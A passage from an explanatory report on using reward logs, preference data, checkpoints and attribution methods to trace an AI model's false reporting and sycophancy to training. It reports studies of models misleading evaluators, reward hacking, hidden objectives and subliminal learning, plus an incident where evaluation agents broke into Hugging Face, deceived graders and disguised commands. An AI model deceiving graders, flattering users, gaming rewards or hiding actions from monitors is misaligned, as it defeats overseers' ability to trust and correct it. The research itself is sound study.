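A subtler problem is that the grader with the command log may ignore the message, for instance because it only reruns the tests and scores the result. False reports would then stop raising the score, but so would a cheerful tone, which misleads nobody. The investigator should therefore also track a harmless feature that raises the score, such as a polite closing line. If politeness still raises the score when the grader has the log and false claims no longer do, the false claims lost their advantage because they were false.

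The comparison also requires honest reports, which successful training can make rare. Once 99% of the model's reports on skipped tests are false, only about 15% of groups of 16 reports will contain even one honest report. The earliest part of the log, from before false reports became habitual, may therefore be the most useful.

### Training on flawed human judgement

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make a model better at misleading people. They trained two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming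 task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
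| Reading, reward model built from general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

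Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward that measured true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that flaws in the other rewards caused much of the misleading. The experiment is the closest real counterpart to splitting a reward log by whether the grader could check the answer.

The programming result is weaker evidence of selection for misleading than it looks. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which resembled how the students checked code. Tests have no beliefs, and the students formed their false beliefs only after training, so strictly speaking, training selected programs for passing two simple tests. The result also depends on just 10 evaluators and is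 barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The evidence is stronger for the reading task, where the reward models had learned from people's judgements and could inherit their mistakes.

### Rewards for guessing

Grading can also encourage false answers even when it marks every one of them wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses grading that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scheme, admitting ignorance is never the best choice, because a guess might be right and a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way.

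The advantage formula shows the effect on training. Suppose a group contains one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one admission of ignorance. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Each wrong guess gets the same advantage as the admission, but the advantages of the three guesses add up to about 0.58, so if the model learns a general habit of guessing, training will strengthen it. False answers can then become more common even though none of them scored higher than an honest one and the grader always had the right answer.

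A developer accused of deception could use such a log in its defence. The defence would be stronger for a mistaken prediction that the repair was sound than for a false statement that the model had run 40 tests. A model doesn't normally have to guess what it did a few minutes ago, although it might in a session too long for it to process.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better by saying it doesn't know, which scores 0.

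OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same work, shows how much the scoring matters. On a test of factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

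None of this proves that a developer trained a particular model to guess. According to the post, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and Vempala, a co-author of the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Only the reward log can show how a given model's graders scored wrong answers and admissions of not knowing.

Reward models may also introduce a bias toward false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models learn this preference, so a plausible fabrication can outscore an admission of ignorance. The paired comparison would then find a gap, and the investigator would have to use the split to determine whether it came from a preference for confident answers or from a false belief.

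### OpenAI's investigations of goblins and flattery

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of the company's own reward data. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

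OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher. The bank would need the same kind of comparison, and OpenAI's audit shows that a large developer can run one on its own records.

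OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, so 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210. It also does not report how much higher the creature outputs scored, or describe retraining the model without the reward. Nor is it clear from the comparison whether the reward favored the word itself or the playful style around it. OpenAI writes in one place that it rewarded metaphors with creatures, and in another that it rewarded a playful style whose examples sometimes contained the words. On the second description, training selected for playfulness, and the goblins were a side effect. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in stored outputs and scoring them again would help distinguish the effect of the word from that of the style.

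The habit also spread to prompts that did not ask for the Nerdy personality. The Nerdy reward did not apply to those prompts, but creature words increased there by nearly the same proportion as they did under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning can reinforce such a habit, and it found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. In the bank's case, the reward that produced the false report may likewise have come from tasks unrelated to payments, or even to code, so a developer that searched only the logs of similar tasks could honestly report finding nothing.

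OpenAI's earlier investigation concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

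As an invented example, suppose the main grader gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main grader alone, the frank answer scores higher. If user ratings then make up 40% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The main grader has not changed, so an investigator who examined only that grader, and not the weights, would miss the cause.

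The account is candid but would not prove much in a tribunal. It calls its findings an "early assessment", says that the changes "may have played a part", and gives no figures from the logs. It also doesn't establish whether users rewarded flattery because they believed it or just because they enjoyed it. It does establish a gap between what the developer intended and what training may have favoured, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy at the time.

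### Training records in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI used training records to explain the agents' conduct. It reviewed the models' reinforcement learning runs and found cases in which agents earned a positive reward for taking unintended shortcuts, which became more common over the runs. The agents also tried to deceive automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, people were misled.

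METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took a different approach to motive, inferring it from the agents' messages and from transcripts of their reasoning during the incident. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks.

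The training records support the claim common to both accounts, that shortcuts to a high score had been rewarded before. They do not show which narrower aim the agents had, because either one could have led to a high score. The transcripts are better evidence of that aim. They are still model outputs, but the agents wrote them while acting rather than afterwards in response to an accusation.

The incident also exposes a weakness in comparisons that depend on whether the grader could check the model's work. METR found that agents had disguised some commands in their transcripts. OpenAI states that the manipulation it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors read. But if a model could alter the command log, some tasks in the "could check" row of the bank's table would belong in the other row, and the comparison would understate how much misleading had increased the model's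 reward.

### The same rewards with different instructions

Two training runs can reward the same outputs and still produce different models. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, models learned to exploit flaws in their graders. Learning these exploits affected their behaviour in other situations differently when the instructions described the exploits as permitted.

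Scores alone may not show whether a model was rewarded for breaking a rule. One coding model might skip the tests against instructions, while another skips them after being told in the prompt that this is acceptable in the exercise. A table of outputs and rewards could look the same for both, although only the first model earned points for breaking a rule. An investigator needs the full prompts to tell the two histories apart, and then has to test how each model behaves elsewhere.

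Those tests have to cover more than ordinary conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broader misbehaviour so that it appears only when the prompt has certain features. A developer that pointed to harmless wording in its training prompts would therefore still have to show that the model behaves well on prompts that resemble those in which it learned the exploit.

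### Replaying a log without the reward

Counterfactual retraining is the most direct way to test whether a score produced a habit. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) comes close to it with a simple driving agent in a simulator. The agent is a table that assigns a value to each action in each situation, and chooses the action with the highest value. Its log stores every update to the table: the situation, the action, the reward, what happened next, the size of the step, and a label for any bad event, such as a collision or leaving the road. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained agent exactly.

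The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The first kept every update, the second skipped updates with bad events, and the third kept those updates but removed the penalties for the events. On the full driving task, the first version reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and the other two from none. In an earlier stage, a loop with no obstacles, the first version succeeded 40 times, the second 27 times, and the third 9 times.

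The method can also explain a single choice. At one junction, the agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, going straight had taken it off the road. Without that experience, the agent would have preferred going straight by 1.49. With the experience but without its penalty, it would still have preferred left, but only by 0.48. The penalty accounted for most of the agent's preference, but the rest of the experience was enough to change its choice.

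In the coding model's case, an investigator would keep every false report in the log but remove the extra points the grader gave by mistake. If the habit disappeared, this would be strong evidence that those points had produced it. Removing the reports altogether would be less informative, because the model would also lose whatever it had learned from the code in them.

Exact replay works only for an agent stored as a table, so it does not carry over to language models. Irfan and colleagues note that other kinds of model would need approximate methods. Even for the driving agent, they edited a fixed log instead of retraining, although an agent trained without the penalties would have explored differently and produced a different log. They also trained each stage only once and did not test whether removing an equal number of ordinary updates would have done similar damage. Changing a language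 model's rewards early in training would change what it wrote later, so the stored outputs would soon stop matching those of the model the replay was meant to reconstruct. An investigator would instead have to retrain the model with a corrected grader or estimate the influence of individual rollouts.

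## What preference datasets and fine-tuning histories can show

A preference dataset keeps each losing answer beside the winning one, so an investigator in the bank's case could check every pair for a false claim that beat an honest admission. Research on sycophancy from 2026 suggests that the dataset could have caused the system's habit of false reporting even if she found no such pair.

### From a preference pair to a change in the model

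Many developers train on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a single-step replacement for training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. DPO needs only the pairs, the model in training, and a frozen reference model, usually the checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning.

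The derivation starts from the goal of the older method, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the reference. A setting called β (beta) fixes the cost of drifting. The model that best meets this goal takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues read this relation backwards. From a trained model and its reference, they work out the reward for which the trained model would be the best one. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, it is

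implicit reward = β × log(trained model's probability of the answer ÷ reference model's probability of the answer).

The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when DPO compares them. DPO also assumes that a rater prefers one answer to another with probability σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the first answer's lead in reward. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

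loss = −log σ(implicit reward of the chosen answer − implicit reward of the rejected answer).

Suppose that the chosen answer falsely claims that all 40 tests passed, the rejected answer admits that no tests ran, and β is 0.5. At the start, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. After some training, the false claim is twice as probable under the model as under the reference, and the admission is half as probable. The implicit rewards are now about 0.35 and −0.35. Their difference is 0.69, so σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. The pair's effect on the parameters is proportional to 1 − σ, which drops from 0.5 to 0.33 as the model learns to rank the two answers as the rater did.

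The loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so it would be the same if the false claim had become half as likely and the admission one eighth as likely. The fact that an answer was marked as chosen therefore doesn't prove that training made it more common, and an investigator has to examine the checkpoints to find out.

With both checkpoints, she can also calculate the implicit reward of answers that never appeared in the dataset. She could take the bank evaluator's prompt and compare the false report with an honest one. If the false report had become three times as likely and the honest one half as likely, the false report's implicit reward would be higher by 0.5 × log 6, or about 0.9. This would be good evidence that preference training pushed the model toward the false report, even if the developer had lost the pairs. It would not show that anyone was misled, because the figure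 reflects everything the pairs taught the model.

A preference pair doesn't record the rater's reason either. As with a reward log, the investigator would have to find out what the rater could see and rule out that the rater chose the response for its better code.

### The explanation from raters' taste

For several years, researchers had a simple explanation of sycophancy, which they attributed mainly to the preference pairs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues trace the common view that preference training causes sycophancy to findings like this one, and object that others repeated it without testing the earlier stages of training. OpenAI suspected users' ratings in its account of the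 GPT-4o update, which fits the same view.

If the explanation were right, an accuser could easily present the evidence by showing the tribunal the pairs in which raters preferred the flattering response. She would still have to show that the raters believed the flattery.

### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, looked for such pairs in a real dataset. They studied OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released its post-training data and checkpoints. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user challenged it in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed. The sycophantic agreement rate, the share of challenges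 after which the model switched from its correct answer to a wrong one, was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained no clear example of this behaviour. Only 4% had more than one exchange with the user. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and in those pairs both answers did what the user asked and differed only in quality. Ratings of all the pairs by a language model showed about as much agreement with the user in chosen answers as in rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A developer could fairly present these figures as evidence that its labels favoured accuracy.

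The cause was which models had written the answers. About half the pairs came from a recipe called delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak model writes every rejected one. For OLMo 3, these were Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Under the same challenges, the large model gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the resulting model gave up correct answers 35% of the time (38% in the paper's detailed results). When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%.

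Reversing the labels also lowered the student's accuracy on the full set of questions to about 39%, compared with 58% under the original labels, partly because its long-winded answers ran out of space. Better evidence comes from 15 training runs with different pairs of teachers, in which the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate (R² = 0.76).

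The implicit reward suggests why. If one model writes all the winning answers and another all the losing ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability of writing a given answer to the second's. That is log(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, for giving way to a challenge, and log(86.4/99.4), or about −0.14, for standing firm. The student could learn to give way even if no pair showed a model doing so, because the pairs trained it to write like the large teacher and unlike the small one, and the large teacher gave way more often.

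This also helps to explain why the student gave way more than twice as often as its more sycophantic teacher, which would be odd if it had simply copied that teacher. When Blank and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the full dataset, without the rejected ones, the rate rose only to 21%. Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers produced rates at least as high as DPO's.

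Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the difference between students could have come from the teachers' difference in size or ability. One pair of teachers helps to separate size from sycophancy because the smaller model was more sycophantic. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave way 46% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version 27%. Students trained to prefer the smaller model's answers gave way 18% of the time, and students trained to prefer the larger model's answers 12%. At least in this case, preferring the more sycophantic teacher's answers produced the more sycophantic students, even though that teacher was smaller.

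Blank and colleagues also tried to find and remove the responsible pairs. They measured how the model's internal activity changed between the checkpoints before and after DPO, and ranked each pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs had little effect, although the same method had worked against a different habit in OLMo 2. Training on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs suggests why. The student gave way 14% of the time after training on 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000, and 31% after 75,000. The last figure is nearly the rate of the released DPO checkpoint, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset and get much the same sycophancy.

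### An earlier origin

Yang and colleagues studied the same OLMo model and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The Perez benchmark measures how often the model sides with the user's stated opinion. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, for example whether the model comforts people who ask for advice when it should be frank.

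In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The 92% figure is the ratio of two Tülu 3 scores on the Perez benchmark, 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. This ratio overstates the earlier checkpoint's share because a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%, not zero. Measured from 50%, the earlier checkpoint had 83% of the later model's excess agreement. The correction weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it, because 83% is still most of the excess.

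Averages can also hide what a training stage did. OLMo 3's ELEPHANT score rose by only 4 points during preference training. Yet on posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, the model went from offering emotional validation in 74% of cases to 88%, and from accepting the poster's framing in 88% to 71%. The rise in validation would support a complaint that this stage contributed to misplaced comfort.

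### Why the two studies point to different stages

Much of the disagreement about OLMo 3 comes from the wording of the user's challenge. Blank and colleagues based their main result on 11 challenges in which the user disputes the model's answer without naming another. In the rebuttals that Yang and colleagues used for SycEval, the user always names a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges in which the user names a wrong answer, and the model gave way almost every time, both before and after DPO.

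| Test of OLMo 3 7B | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Earlier score as a share of the later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, user names no answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 40% |
| Blank and colleagues, user names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 101% |
| Yang and colleagues, user names a wrong answer (SycEval) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 95% |
| Yang and colleagues, user states an opinion (Perez) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 97% |
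| Yang and colleagues, user seeks advice (ELEPHANT) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 95% |

The two results from Blank and colleagues use the same checkpoints and questions. DPO more than doubles sycophancy with one kind of challenge but barely changes it with the other, because the model was already so compliant that sycophancy had little room to rise. The ranking of the teachers also depends on the wording, since the small Qwen model gave way slightly more often than the large one (59% against 54%) when the user named a wrong answer.

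Both studies found that Tülu 3's official preference training reduced its tendency to give up correct answers. Blank and colleagues then retrained Tülu 3 on new answers from the two Qwen teachers, and the rate at which it gave up correct answers rose from 11% to 27%. The evidence therefore supports blaming a particular way of making the pairs for a particular kind of sycophancy, but not blaming preference training in general.

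A tribunal therefore has to define the conduct before it asks which training stage produced it. Suppose the bank's evaluator had asked whether the model was sure about the tests, without naming an alternative, or had supplied the false answer herself by insisting that test 12 must have passed. Both conversations could end in the same false statement, but the developer's records could show that the model's readiness to make it came from a different stage in each case.

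### Reading a dataset for incriminating examples

An accuser who searches a preference dataset will usually find examples that seem to support the accusation. In OLMo 3's data, when only one of two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer won about one time in ten. Those pairs would look damaging if presented alone, but the opposite label was far more common, and the experiments with teachers suggest that the sycophancy came from elsewhere. The tribunal should ask for the comparable pairs that went the other way, and for evidence that the selected pairs affected the model.

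A developer that finds no incriminating pair has an equally weak argument. Removing any single pair from OLMo 3's dataset would not have changed the model's behavior, but removing the whole dataset or choosing different teachers clearly would have. This is a familiar problem in causation, where many small contributions are together sufficient for a result but no single one is necessary.

Measurements inside the model can detect differences that a reader misses, but they are weak evidence on their own. Yang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the same questions, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then scored samples of training data by how strongly each one activated it. Chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families, even though the rater in the other study had found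 no more agreement in OLMo 3's chosen answers than in its rejected ones. Both findings could be true if the signal is spread thinly through the text. For OLMo 3, however, the median difference was zero, and pushing the model's activity along the direction at the selected layer barely changed its answers.

High-scoring examples also look harmless. In OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset, a typical item is an arithmetic problem about a Mr. Johnson weighing his cows. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data often contains named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly detect a style. They do not claim that the scores prove causation.

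The bank's best use of a preference dataset would be to experiment on the whole of it. The investigator could reverse the labels, change the models that wrote the answers, or equalise the teachers' rates of false reporting, and then retrain. She would also need to know who or what had applied the labels. In delta learning, the stronger model's answer is automatically labelled as the better one, and nobody compares the two. Such a dataset can make a model more misleading even if no judge was ever misled, so the accuser could not establish the second of her four propositions at this stage.

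### Comparing checkpoints

A fine-tuning history consists of successive checkpoints and the data and settings that led from each one to the next. An investigator can give every checkpoint the same test and see where a habit appeared, grew or faded. The comparison depends heavily on having all of them. On SycEval, SmolLM3 gave up correct answers 65.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. With only those two checkpoints, a developer could claim that fine-tuning had reduced sycophancy. But between them came an intermediate stage, called mid-training, after which the rate was 24.5%. Supervised fine-tuning had more than doubled it. (The mid-trained model tends to answer in loose reasoning text, and Yang and colleagues caution against comparing its scores directly on ELEPHANT, so the size of the jump is uncertain.)

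Some models combine more than one training branch. The released SmolLM3 merges the parameters of two checkpoints, one from preference training and one specialised in long texts. The first abandoned correct answers 48.0% of the time and the second 50.6%, while the merged model did so 42.6% of the time. An investigator dividing the model's history into segments with and without selection for an effect would have to follow both branches, and could not assume that the merged model falls between them.

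Even a complete set of checkpoints shows when a habit changed but not why, because a training stage introduces new data, a new training method, new settings and often new teachers all at once. Blank and colleagues could learn more about the cause because they reran the preference stage, changing one element at a time.

The published records can also be incomplete for the critical stage of training. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage of reinforcement learning, more than in supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined. The released data for that stage include prompts and rewards but no outputs, so outsiders can see that agreement increased but can't compare the answers that earned rewards with those that didn't.

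### Searching for a hidden objective

The studies of sycophancy looked for the source of a known habit, but a tribunal may not know what it is looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

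This is encouraging for anyone who asks a developer for its training data, but the fourth team lacked the model's parameters as well as the data, so the contest doesn't show how much the data alone helped. The data were also unusually helpful, because the model had learned about the errors from documents that described them in plain words, which a team could find by searching. A real developer's dataset might contain only examples of the behaviour, or not even those, as with OLMo 3.

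*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and do not admit to it when asked. An automated investigator had more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations. More thorough training against disclosure also made the behaviours harder to find. The fine-tuning history can therefore help a tribunal decide how much weight to give a clean audit. If the records contain many examples of the model denying a certain habit, its denial under questioning is little evidence that the habit is absent, and an auditor's failure to find the habit is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

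### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher gives the teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and has it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes the student on those answers without the instruction and asks the student about animals. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a student trained only on numbers names owls, as the teacher would, and even mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

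The transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. It can also occur between different models if the requests cover a wide range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process images as well as text, and finds that it grows with the amount of teacher data. The conditions for transfer are common because developers often train a new model on the outputs of an earlier one from the same family.

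These experiments do not show that every trait passes from teacher to student equally well, and a habit of false reporting is very different from a love of owls. But they do make it harder for a developer to rely on filtering as a defence. Even if the bank's developer had filtered out every example that mentioned a test, it could not rule out that the habit came from the older model that wrote the rest. The investigator would have to test that older model, or repeat the fine-tuning with a teacher that reports honestly.

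People can also exploit such effects on purpose. In logit-linear selection, a researcher writes an instruction describing the desired trait and measures how much it changes a teacher model's probability of writing each answer in an existing preference dataset. A pair ranks high if the instruction makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the highest-ranked pairs can make the student model behave as if it had received the instruction. Blank and colleagues tested this with an instruction telling the model to yield when someone disputes its answer. Training on the selected pairs raised sycophancy when they came from an older public dataset, but hardly more than training on random pairs did when they came from OLMo 3's delta-learning data.

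In a preference dataset, the selected pairs could all look innocent even if the selection was deliberate. The evidence of purpose would then be in the program that ranked the pairs and the instruction it used. An investigator who receives only the finished dataset would miss both.

### Who did the selecting

Several companies may have shaped a model before it reaches a customer. Suppose one company developed the bank's coding model, and a second fine-tuned it for financial software using training answers from a third company's model. The bank may be able to prove that training selected for the false reports and still accuse the wrong company.

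In the simplest case, the fine-tuner selected the training reports that caused the false reporting. Its reviewers read reports without the command log and approved the ones that claimed success, and the company trained the model on those. The rate of false reporting would then be low before fine-tuning and high afterward. Testing both checkpoints would distinguish this case from one in which the original model already had the habit. If the rate was the same before and after, the developer is the more likely source, though the fine-tuner's reviewers may have preserved a habit that would otherwise have faded.

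If the teacher model's false reports survived training because they misled judges, the copies in the third company's model arguably inherit that function, though the company only passed the habit on. A rule that requires care could still hold the company responsible, because it could have noticed false reports among its fine-tuning examples. If the trait was passed on through unrelated text, reading the examples would not have warned the company, and the tribunal would have to ask whether it should have tested the teacher. If somebody had merely instructed the teacher to write false reports, the teacher would have no history of selection to pass on, and the purpose would be that of the person who wrote the instruction.

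OLMo 3 illustrates a further possibility, that pairing two models in training can make a student more sycophantic than either of them. Alibaba trained both Qwen models, and the Allen Institute for AI paired them in its recipe. Whatever selection lay behind the large teacher's own sycophancy rate of 13.6%, it can't fully account for a student that gives way 35% of the time. The pairing favoured the stronger model's writing, and the extra sycophancy was a side effect. In the terms of the toy with the green balls, there was selection of sycophancy at this stage without selection for it.

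That would be a good defence under a rule that requires purpose, but a weaker one under a rule that requires care. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which developers can measure before training. A developer that knew of a large difference and went ahead would have foreseen the result. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, foreseeing a result is not enough to make it intended, just as Bob did not intend to burn Alice's car.

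Yang and colleagues conclude from their results that if sycophancy comes mostly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, developers' choices of data are more to blame than the tastes of the people who rate answers. But they note that much of the fine-tuning data they examined came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. Raters' tastes could therefore have shaped those models' answers, which later models then learned from as ordinary examples. The recipes for the frontier models are not public, so the researchers could not trace the sycophancy further back. A tribunal with authority over only the last company in the chain would have the same difficulty.

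## Tracing an output to its training data

Tests on successive checkpoints can show which stage of training produced a habit, but a stage may contain hundreds of thousands of examples. Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating which of those examples contributed to the habit. In the bank's case, an expert witness might testify that 2,000 examples taught the coding model to report tests it had not run. This is a claim about how the model would have behaved if the developer had trained it without those examples, but nobody has built that version.

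### Retraining without the suspect examples

Counterfactual retraining builds the model that would have existed without the suspect examples. The investigator returns to the checkpoint from before the relevant training stage, removes those examples, repeats the stage with everything else unchanged, and measures the rate of false reports again. The drop in that rate is the examples' contribution.

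She needs controls to interpret the drop. Removing any 2,000 examples might change the model a little, so she also retrains without 2,000 randomly chosen ones. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so she repeats each version with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Suppose the original model makes false reports in 30% of sessions where it skipped the tests. Three runs without the suspect examples give 9%, 12% and 15%, and three runs without randomly chosen examples give 27%, 29% and 31%. The suspect examples clearly contributed. If the random removals had given results from 10% to 35%, a single result of 12% without the suspect examples would prove very little.

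Removing the suspect pairs from a preference dataset tests more directly whether they contributed to the habit than swapping their labels does. Swapped pairs train the model toward the opposite behavior, so the habit may weaken even if the original pairs had nothing to do with it.

To test an output's origins by retraining, an investigator needs the starting checkpoint, the complete data for the stage, the code and settings, and a fresh training run for every version and seed. For reinforcement learning, she also needs the graders, because the retrained model will write new outputs that must be graded. Replaying a stored log exactly worked for a simple driving agent but does not work for a language model. Testing every example separately is infeasible, since a dataset of 378,341 pairs would take 378,341 runs. Researchers therefore use methods that need less computation to pick out the examples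 most likely to be responsible, and retrain only to check those.

### Cheaper estimates

In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied influence functions, an older tool from statistics, to neural networks. An influence function estimates the result of removing one example without any retraining:

predicted change in *f* = (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

- *f* is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logarithm of the probability of the false report. Its gradient, ∇*f*, lists how much *f* would change with a small change in each parameter.
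- *z* is the example, *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on it, and ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of that loss.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training examples curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the loss of one example's pull into an estimate of how far the parameters would move.
- *n* is the number of training examples.

A toy model with one parameter illustrates the formula. The parameter θ is the share of reports that claim untested success. An example has *x* = 1 if it makes such a claim and *x* = 0 otherwise, and its loss is ½(θ − *x*)². If one of ten examples makes such a claim, training gives the average, θ = 0.1. To predict the effect on θ of removing that example, let *f* be θ itself, so ∇*f* = 1. The second derivative of the loss, *H*, is also 1. The gradient of the example's loss at θ = 0.1 is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the predicted change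 is −0.9/10 = −0.09. The formula puts the new θ at 0.01, while retraining on the other nine examples gives 0.

This is much harder for language models. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate its effect. The formula also assumes that the loss is shaped like a single smooth bowl and that training has reached the bottom, which is not true of language models.

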